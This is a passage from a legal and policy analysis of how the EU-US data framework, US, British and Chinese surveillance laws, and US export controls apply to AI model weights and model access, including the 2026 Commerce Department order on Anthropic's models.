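While the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court changed the position of the FTC. President Trump had dismissed two of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in 2025 without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, the grounds the statute permitted. Both sued. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Bedoya then resigned, that a district court ruled that Slaughter could return to work, and that the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

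On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and that the Constitution places all such power under the president's control.

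noyb responded the same day. The EU treaties and Article 8 of the Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection, and a foreign country must offer essentially equivalent protection. The Commission had named the FTC as that authority, and noyb counted 259 references to it in the decision approving the framework. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review the framework. Its chair, Anu Talus, pointed out that the decision expressly mentions the FTC's independence and the limits on dismissing commissioners.

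Officials from both sides replied at a privacy conference in November, which Duball attended for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect because the FTC could still enforce the law, and its existing settlements with companies and commitments to the Commission remained valid. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and did not affect government access to data. She said the Commission was still assessing the situation.

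### Who has the better argument?

The 259 references to the enforcer prove little, because a long decision about company promises will mention the enforcer often, and many of those references would be just as accurate if the president could fire the commissioners at will. noyb also goes too far in saying that the United States no longer has any independent authorities. Roberts accepted that some offices do not carry executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

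noyb's legal argument is much better than its arithmetic. The GDPR expressly tells the Commission to consider whether a foreign country has an independent supervisory authority that works effectively. Inside the EU, the Court of Justice has taken independence very seriously. In 2014 it held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early, because a regulator who fears dismissal may try to please the government. The same reasoning applies to an FTC commissioner whom the president can dismiss without giving a reason.

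The Commission can answer that American protections need only be essentially equivalent to the EU's, not identical. The General Court accepted an unusual tribunal in Latombe because other safeguards protected its judges. But it is hard to see which safeguard could now protect an FTC commissioner from dismissal. Congress cannot restore the old protection, because the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional. The EU cannot easily drop its own requirement either, because, as Schrems points out, that would take a unanimous change to the EU treaties. Negotiators could look for a different American enforcer, but few candidates would be outside the president's control.

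Klingvall is right that the FTC does not supervise intelligence agencies and that surveillance brought down both earlier frameworks. But the Commission must also find that protection is adequate on the commercial side. In Schrems I, the Court of Justice said that a scheme based on companies' own promises depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations, so a commercial problem could still threaten the framework.

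Greenstein's reply addresses whether the FTC can still act, but the objection is that a president could now stop it from acting, for instance against a company the White House favours. Greenstein also noted that a complaint goes to the company, then to an independent dispute body and then to arbitration, so only serious cases reach the FTC. The ruling therefore matters most in the rare case where a company ignores all the earlier steps and only a public enforcer can compel it to comply.

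The officials are probably right that Europeans have noticed no difference so far. But noyb has the stronger legal case, and the European Data Protection Board's letter suggests that campaigners are not the only ones concerned.

### The oversight board

The framework also has a problem on the government-access side. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, did not resign, and the administration dismissed them. They sued. The administration also dismissed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the lawsuit. One Republican member remained.

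On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington ruled the dismissals unlawful. Walton wrote that if the president could remove members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. But on 1 July an appeals court suspended the members' reinstatement until it could decide the case. Later that month the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension.

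The order from the D.C. Circuit (2025) shows that the judges must first decide whether the statute restricts the president's power to remove board members. If it does not, the government wins without any constitutional argument. If it does, the government can rely on Slaughter. LeBlanc and Felten could respond that the board holds little or no executive power because it only studies and advises, whereas the FTC brings cases and makes rules. The Supreme Court has left some room for that argument, but neither of Roberts's examples is much like the board.

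The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board. Even a victory might not get the board working again. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), one of the two men had a term running until January 2028, but the other, Felten, could stay only until January 2026. At most one of them could therefore return, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Nash reported that it had no quorum in November 2025, and it is unclear whether the president has filled any seats since.

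Slaughter damaged the framework by removing a protection that the Commission had described in its decision. The dismissals also disabled a board that the General Court had cited to explain why the review court was independent, and a ruling for the government would confirm that presidents may do this again. American judges have no reason to consider these effects, because they have to decide how much control the US Constitution and a US statute give the president. A domestic ruling on an unrelated subject can therefore take away something a foreign court relied on, even if the foreign government has no part in the case.

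Slaughter also complicates the usual advice that a statute is safer than an executive order. The FTC lost its independence even though a statute had granted it. The review court's judges get their protection from the executive branch, so Slaughter, which concerned limits Congress had imposed on the president, does not directly affect them. Trump has left Executive Order 14086 in place, though he revoked more than 80 other orders on his first day back in office. Nash thinks Trump is unlikely to revoke it unless he wants to undo the adequacy decision, and expects that revoking it would make doing business more expensive. Those costs may discourage revocation, but they would not legally prevent a future president who weighs them differently from revoking the order.

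### What could end the framework, and when

The Commission could end the framework itself. Under the General Court's reasoning, it should at least reconsider its decision when US law changes in an important way, and Slaughter is the clearest such change so far. Nearly five months after that ruling, the Commission had still not finished its assessment. It also kept Safe Harbor in 2013 despite finding serious faults in it, because withdrawal would have harmed companies. That pressure is growing, as the number of certified companies rose from more than 2,800 in October 2025, according to Allioui, to more than 3,700 by November 2026. An amendment seems more likely than a withdrawal, but the Commission would need another independent enforcer to name in the amended decision.

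The Court of Justice could annul the framework in Latombe's case, possibly in 2027 if the appeal takes a normal length of time. It could also avoid the main questions by finding that Latombe had no standing. Slaughter probably came too late to help him, because the Commission could hardly have based its 2023 decision on a judgment issued three years later, and American courts were still applying the 1935 precedent at the time. He might argue that the Supreme Court declared what the Constitution had always meant, so the FTC's independence was already invalid in 2023, but none of his four grounds mentions the FTC.

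Schrems's next case would face no such obstacle if it came through a national court. Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*, reported in July that Schrems had announced a new challenge. Duball wrote that Schrems was drafting it in August but had not filed it by mid-November. The challenge would rest on the FTC's loss of independence and could also cite the condition of the oversight board. The two earlier Schrems cases took between two and nearly five years from complaint to judgment. At that pace, a complaint filed in early 2027 would produce a ruling between 2029 and 2031. By then another president will be in office and may have repaired the framework or revoked the order it depends on.

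## Can surveillance law reach model weights and foreign data centres?

Surveillance law can probably reach model weights held by a company that the government can compel and that can decrypt them. There is no public record of a government taking model weights this way. But a promise to keep weights, users' prompts or test results confidential does not suspend either side's surveillance laws, and in the United States a memorandum cannot override a statute.

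### Which companies Section 702 covers

Section 702, the surveillance power at the centre of Schrems II, lets US agencies demand help only from an "electronic communication service provider". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the definition before 2024 already included telecommunications carriers, email and messaging services, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. The last group includes the large cloud companies.

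The surveillance law's definition did not clearly include a company that runs a data centre but provides no communications or public cloud service. In 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sided with an unnamed company that had objected to taking part in surveillance. The published ruling is redacted, but NCJA's *privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, a news summary, cites sources who said the case concerned a data centre service. The judges reportedly found that the service fell outside the definition because it did not itself let users send or receive messages. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023.

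Congress overrode both courts in April 2024 by extending the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted hotels and similar public accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The law firm ZwillGen had described an earlier version in *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) as an attempt to overrule the two decisions. The new wording covers a data centre operator that has access to the machines, even if it does not handle anyone's messages.

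Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that the same wording could cover barber shops, gyms and the landlords of office buildings. The drafters kept the wording vague because the type of company in the court case was classified. Goitein also warned that a business unable to separate one customer's messages from another's might have to give the NSA access to its equipment.

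The Senate Intelligence Committee tried to narrow the change in its *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Warner, 2024), which its chairman put on record. The statement limits the new definition to the type of provider in the court case. The committee describes the number of companies concerned as extremely small and expects the Justice Department to report every six months on how it uses the definition. The Biden administration made a similar commitment, but Goitein points out that it does not bind later administrations. If the reports about the case are right, even the narrow reading covers data centres, so the commitment protects companies that house AI chips much less than it protects barbers and landlords.

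### What Congress did in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Five-year and eighteen-month renewals both failed that month, and Congress passed short extensions instead. The second, which the House passed 261 to 111, was for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Support among Democrats collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as temporary head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Members of both parties helped defeat a last attempt at a temporary extension, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026).

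Section 702 and the rest of Title VII of the surveillance act, including the 2024 definition, ceased to be law on 12 June 2026. But collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders, authorisations and directives already in effect remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Until then, the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying a directive.

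It is less clear whether the government can now send a first directive to a company that had none before June. The transition rules preserve existing directives, which suggests that it cannot. But they also preserve the authorisations under which the government issues directives, so it could argue that it still can.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally have to get a separate court order for each target by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary private AI developer in Europe would rarely fit that description. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, but an order without statutory authority would probably not compel companies to help.

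Supporters hoped to revive Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January, but negotiators had not agreed on this by 18 November. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits until next year, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Most of the argument is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, but a warrant requirement would not help a foreign developer. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition of a provider, which matters more for AI arrangements.

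### Weights, prompts and test results

US law defines an electronic communication very broadly, as almost any transfer of data by wire, radio or similar means. A user's prompt to a chatbot easily fits this definition. Weights are a less obvious case, but a developer who uploads them to a cloud service is also sending data over a network for storage. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites Apple as reporting that a foreign intelligence order can require content stored in its cloud, including photos and device backups. A file of weights seems no different in principle from a backup.

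The purpose of the collection is a bigger obstacle. The target can be a company, but a significant purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence in a category the surveillance court has approved. In January 2026 Goitein listed four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and certain drug trafficking. A private company's language model does not fit naturally into any of them, unless the company has government ties or the model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

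A foreign government's AI testing institute, however, clearly falls in the first category. Its test results and its messages to partner institutes may therefore be more exposed to surveillance than a commercial developer's weights. The court's March 2026 order is still secret, so the categories may have changed.

### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 deals with criminal investigations. Before it, US investigators who wanted evidence abroad often had to ask the other government for it under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The United States made its first such treaty with Switzerland in 1977, because criminals were hiding money behind Swiss banking secrecy (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*). Microsoft later refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed that existing law did not reach them.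 Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* now requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The rule covers customer records and the contents of communications, and it applies to communication services and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. It did not create a new kind of demand, and investigators generally still need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, to obtain contents.

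Weights that a customer stores with a cloud company would probably count as contents, because the statute covers data sent electronically to such a service for storage. No court appears to have decided the point. This rule may not apply to a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers, but prosecutors could use an ordinary search warrant or subpoena if the developer is within US jurisdiction.

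US courts do not agree on what "control" means. Some require a legal right to obtain the data, while others accept the practical ability to get it. An American parent company whose engineers can log in to a foreign subsidiary's systems has a weak case for refusing to hand over the data. It would have a stronger case if the subsidiary had its own staff and systems and the parent could not retrieve customers' files.

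The US government must suspect a crime to use the CLOUD Act, so it could not use the Act to copy a foreign model simply because the model was good. It could, however, investigate whether a developer had stolen an American company's trade secrets or used smuggled chips, and the weights might be evidence of either.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

A British technical capability notice orders a company to maintain the ability to help investigators, for instance by keeping a way to decrypt its users' data. The authorities need a separate warrant to get the data. The home secretary issues these notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and the company must normally keep them secret.

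Apple's Advanced Data Protection option keeps the encryption keys for customers' iCloud accounts on their own devices, so Apple cannot read the contents. Apple withdrew the option from British users in February 2025 after receiving a notice from the British government, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. That August, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued another order in September.

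Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November, judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed publicly that the government had given Apple a notice. They have not yet considered whether the notice was lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. The government has not published the notice. On 21 November, users outside Britain could still turn on the stronger encryption, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

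The secrecy matters for an AI arrangement because an order of this kind could weaken a data centre's security without the partner government finding out. According to a letter to the tribunal from two members of Congress, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Britain let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but prohibited it from discussing the matter in further detail with Congress. If Britain did retreat in August 2025, it did so because of American diplomatic pressure, before any court had ruled on the notice.

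A notice could also affect stored weights, because the British definition of a telecommunications operator includes many cloud companies. The Act lets the government require an operator to remove encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. It does not mention encryption that a customer applied independently before uploading the weights.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Neither article is limited to communications companies or to a particular kind of data, so they seem to cover weights, prompts and test results.

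Chinese officials answer that the law also requires intelligence work to respect people's rights, and that China does not ask its companies to break other countries' laws. Under the law, help must be given "in accordance with law", but companies have no procedure for contesting a request before an independent court. There is little public evidence of how often the agencies make such requests or how companies respond. The American and British systems are also secretive, but companies can challenge an order before judges, as Apple has done.

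China did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but its law could still affect the countries that did. Alibaba, for example, runs data centres in Singapore. A signatory that wanted to protect weights from Chinese intelligence would have to consider who owns a data centre as well as where it is located.

### A European developer's weights in a German data centre

Suppose a French developer with no American office stores its model weights in Frankfurt, in a data centre owned by a US cloud company's German subsidiary. Several governments might try to get the weights from the operator.

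| Who might demand the weights | Legal basis | How the operator could resist | If only the developer holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors | A warrant, with the CLOUD Act removing the objection that the data is abroad | Argue that the US company does not control the data, or that EU law forbids disclosure | The operator can give them only an encrypted file |
| US intelligence agencies | Section 702, while existing approvals last | Challenge the directive before the surveillance court, in secret | The same, though the agencies could demand other technical help |
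| German prosecutors | German criminal procedure | Challenge the order in a German court | They would have to pursue the developer, with French help |
| British authorities | Investigatory Powers Act, if the operator serves British customers | Ask the government to review the notice, then go to the tribunal | The power to require decryption covers only the operator's own encryption |
| Chinese intelligence agencies | National Intelligence Law, if the operator has staff or business in China | Refuse, at some risk to those staff and that business | The operator can give them only an encrypted file |

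The American demands are the most contested. In an opinion written for Germany's interior ministry before the repeal, scholars at the University of Cologne concluded that Section 702 applied to all cloud companies and data centres. The ministry had also asked about a US company's German subsidiary running a cloud on German soil, according to a summary by datenrecht.ch. The scholars found that US authorities have far-reaching access even to data in European data centres, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

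That conclusion is better supported for the CLOUD Act than for Section 702. The CLOUD Act expressly covers data abroad, but only for demands under the same chapter of US law, which does not include Section 702. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as collection from communications systems inside the United States. The operator could therefore argue that Section 702 does not reach a file that never leaves Frankfurt. The argument would be weaker if staff in the United States could open the file.

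EU law gives the operator another reason to refuse. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the Union where this would conflict with EU or national law. A company may still comply with a foreign order if, among other things, the order gives reasons and a court can review the company's objections. A warrant for one file might meet those conditions, but a secret intelligence directive probably would not. The operator could then face contempt proceedings in the United States for refusing, or penalties in Europe for complying.

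The developer can avoid much of this by encrypting the weights before uploading them and keeping the keys in France. Storing the keys with the operator would give less protection, because a government could demand the keys as well.

Encryption works best for weights in storage. To run the model, the developer has to decrypt the weights on the operator's chips, where someone who controls the machines may be able to copy them. Some newer chips offer "confidential computing", which isolates data from the data centre's staff while the chip is using it. The developer must then trust the chip maker, which is usually American too. The operator will still know who connects to the model, when, and how much data they exchange.

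### What is known to have happened

US agencies use Section 702 on a large scale. The government reported 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The tribunal has confirmed the British notice to Apple. None of this evidence involves model weights.

There is also little evidence about European data in American-owned data centres. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. The executive added that this had never happened. The testimony concerned personal data, but the distinction between what the law allows and what has happened also applies to weights.

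Defenders of these laws can reasonably reply that Congress wrote Section 702 to intercept communications, and that using it to copy an AI model would be new. A company could object that a file of weights contains no information about a foreign government's plans. The US government also has little reason to try this on a French developer while American companies make the strongest models. A Chinese developer renting American-owned computing power in a third country would be a more likely target.

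The government would still have a respectable case, because the law defines communications and foreign intelligence broadly. It would probably argue that case in the surveillance court, where the public might not learn of the dispute for years, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The lack of examples would also reassure a company estimating its practical risk more than it would reassure a European judge, who, after the Schrems cases, would look at what the law allows.

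## Does US law allow export controls on model weights and model access?

US law probably lets the government control exports of model weights. Its power under current law to control who may use a model that stays on American servers is much more doubtful. The Commerce Department claimed both powers in June 2026, when it required a licence for any foreign national to access Anthropic's two newest models. It withdrew the requirement eighteen days later, apparently before any court had considered it.

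### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) applies to commodities, software and technology. Exporting them usually means sending or carrying them out of the United States, including by electronic transmission. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a California company shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa, it has exported them to Brazil.

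"Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Act defines it as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint is the standard example. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item, or exchange of words or documents with someone, actually reveals technology or source code.

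Weights fit these definitions fairly well, because nobody can run a trained model without them. The Harvard Law Review concludes that giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably a release of technology. One could dispute which item the weights are "necessary" for, since they are most of the model itself and not instructions for making one.

Most exports need no licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one for items on its control list, depending on the destination, and for other items when the recipient or intended use raises concerns. It can also privately send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to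 particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

### The first control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set quotas for chips, controlled model weights through a new entry on the control list, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS treated weights as technology rather than software.

The category covered the weights of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. The law firm King & Spalding noted that it excluded all open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also covered weights that a company produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

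The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was meant to secure model weights while letting approved customers abroad continue using the models. BIS thought that storing weights abroad carried some risk of theft even when the recipient was a trusted company in an allied country with good export controls. But it accepted that American developers might need to keep models in foreign data centres to serve foreign customers well.

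A developer needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would review every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that an exception let companies headquartered in certain allied countries receive weights without an individual licence. The exception covered eighteen countries, but of the nine governments that later joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration, it included only Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

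No one ever had to comply with these controls. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the rule two days before that date, and its head told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally removed 4E091. The rest of that rule mainly concerns chips and data centres, and it does not appear to put any new control on weights.

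BIS deleted the separate category for model weights within days of the United States signing the San Francisco Declaration. Unpublished weights are still generally subject to the EAR, so a developer would need a licence to send them to a country under a broad US embargo, or to a recipient or for a use that BIS has restricted. No standing rule seems to require a licence for most other transfers.

### Eighteen days in June

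On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order created no compulsory licence. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government early access to its new model, but the government still issued the export order.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, a few days after the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It required a licence to export or reexport Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer restrictions that only selected organisations could use. The letter also covered access by any foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90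 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that evening. Its other models stayed available.

The government was concerned that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that most of the public account came secondhand, often from people with an interest in the outcome.

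In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and government agencies qualified. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used.

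The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic told customers that Fable 5 would be available worldwide from 1 July, DW reported. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. It was available to American organisations, but Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before extending access to more partners at home and abroad (MLex, 2026).

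### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick's letter relied partly on a section of ECRA about emerging technology that is essential to national security. The section allows interim controls and lists a notice to one person as an example, so the Commerce Department could act by letter. The section is also not limited to particular countries, so it supports a worldwide order better than the letter's other ground does.

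However, the interim controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through a multi-department process. Under the Act, the government must allow a period for public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back American research, and whether they would work. There is no public sign that it did this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government could point to BIS's 2018 request for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that request covered broad fields such as neural networks and came long before either model existed.

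Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence that Fable 5 added little fits the first approach. ECRA seems to favour that approach too, since it requires officials to consider what has been developed abroad. The government's best reply is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so officials cannot always wait for a careful comparison.

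The letter's other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR. This section lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item, even one not on the control list, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about such services, but it found no precedent for using the section against every foreign person in every country.

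The military-intelligence ground looks too narrow for the order that Lutnick based on it. The Commerce Department might argue that it had to cover everyone because a Chinese or Russian agency could easily open an account through a front company in a third country. That risk would justify strict checks on customers, or a licence requirement for places where diversion is common, but it does much less to justify cutting off a Canadian programmer or a hospital in Japan. Harvard Law Review also points out that the letter never identified the military-intelligence use it was supposed to prevent.

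### Does answering a prompt release a model?

Even if one of these grounds were sound, it would allow BIS to require licences only for exports, reexports and transfers. The letter therefore also depended on the claim that Anthropic exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it.

The user sends a prompt over the internet to a server, usually in the United States. The server runs the model and sends back an answer. The user never receives the weights, architecture or source code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says that access to a capability crosses the border, while the technology stays in place.

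BIS had considered similar services before, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It took the view that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider does not hand over source code or technology. Mayer Brown says companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS may change its position, but the letter seems to have treated access as covered without explaining why the earlier advice no longer applied.

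The EAR's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people can barely read. Giving source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. Someone who uses a hosted model receives even less than object code.

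This comparison only helps with users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a user in Toronto or London, the argument is simpler: Anthropic sends only the answer abroad, not the model.

The government would probably argue that providing enough of a model's answers can amount to providing the model. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way, so it would struggle to deny that the risk is real.

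Distillation is the best argument for treating access as an export, but it proves less than the Commerce Department needed to show. It produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the original but does not contain the original's weights. It also requires a deliberate campaign of questions, which most users never attempt. If the mere possibility of distillation made every account an export, it would be hard to explain why BIS excludes potential access in general and object code in particular. A rule against selling foreign laboratories the volume of answers that distillation requires would be easier to defend.

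A more promising theory applies export controls to a model's answers instead of the model itself. If a model tells a foreign user how to make a controlled item, the answer may count as technology, regardless of who or what wrote it. A separate Just Security article on AI outputs argues that the law already works this way, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised the same possibility for the Anthropic letter. This theory would avoid the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on answers that contain such information. The letter applied to the models as a whole and didn't name any controlled item they might help to make.

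Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Its supporters presumably think BIS lacks this power now, although courts usually give little weight to unpassed bills when interpreting existing law.

### Would another law have worked better?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate many kinds of transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Treasury has already used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. It therefore suits controls on model access better than export law does.

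The Act also does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials", and a customer could argue that a language model's answers qualify. Harvard Law Review also considered an existing emergency order on information technology, but that order was written to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States, not to keep American products in. The Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The government would probably have needed a new emergency declaration or sanctions order, which it could not have prepared as quickly as a letter to one company.

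Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR did not cover its models because they were already available to the public. The regulations exempt published software and technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, the exemption is plausible here. The argument seems weak for a closed model, because Anthropic had offered the public a service but kept the weights private.

### The Legion lawsuit

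Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Negotiation restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also do better by negotiating than by suing.

A customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, sued instead, filing its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that runs on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

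Legion said that its contract gave it a right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

The government could have questioned whether Legion had standing to sue, because the letter was addressed to Anthropic and did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers. Legion had a good answer for its Canadian developers, because the letter clearly covered them. For its American staff, Legion could have argued that the worldwide shutdown was a predictable result of giving Anthropic 90 minutes to sort its users by nationality.

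By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling or settlement. Lifting the controls probably made most of the case moot, since federal courts do not decide disputes that no longer matter to the parties. Legion could invoke two exceptions. A government that stops the conduct it was sued over must normally show that it is not reasonably likely to resume it, and the Commerce Department could send another letter at any time. Legion could also argue that an order lasting eighteen days will nearly always end before a judge can rule. It is unclear whether Legion has pursued either argument. If it has not, the legality of the June letter may never be settled, and the Commerce Department can rely on the same theory next time.

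### Why weights are easier to control than access

The table applies the current definitions to five situations.

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A developer copies unpublished weights to a server in another country | Yes, in the ordinary sense of sending an item abroad |
| A foreign engineer on a temporary visa opens the weights in California | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in Canada sends prompts to a model on an American server | Doubtful, and earlier BIS advice suggests not |
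| A model gives a foreign user instructions for making a controlled item | Possibly, but the export would be the answer and not the model |
| Anyone downloads weights that the developer has published | Probably not, because published technology is outside the EAR |

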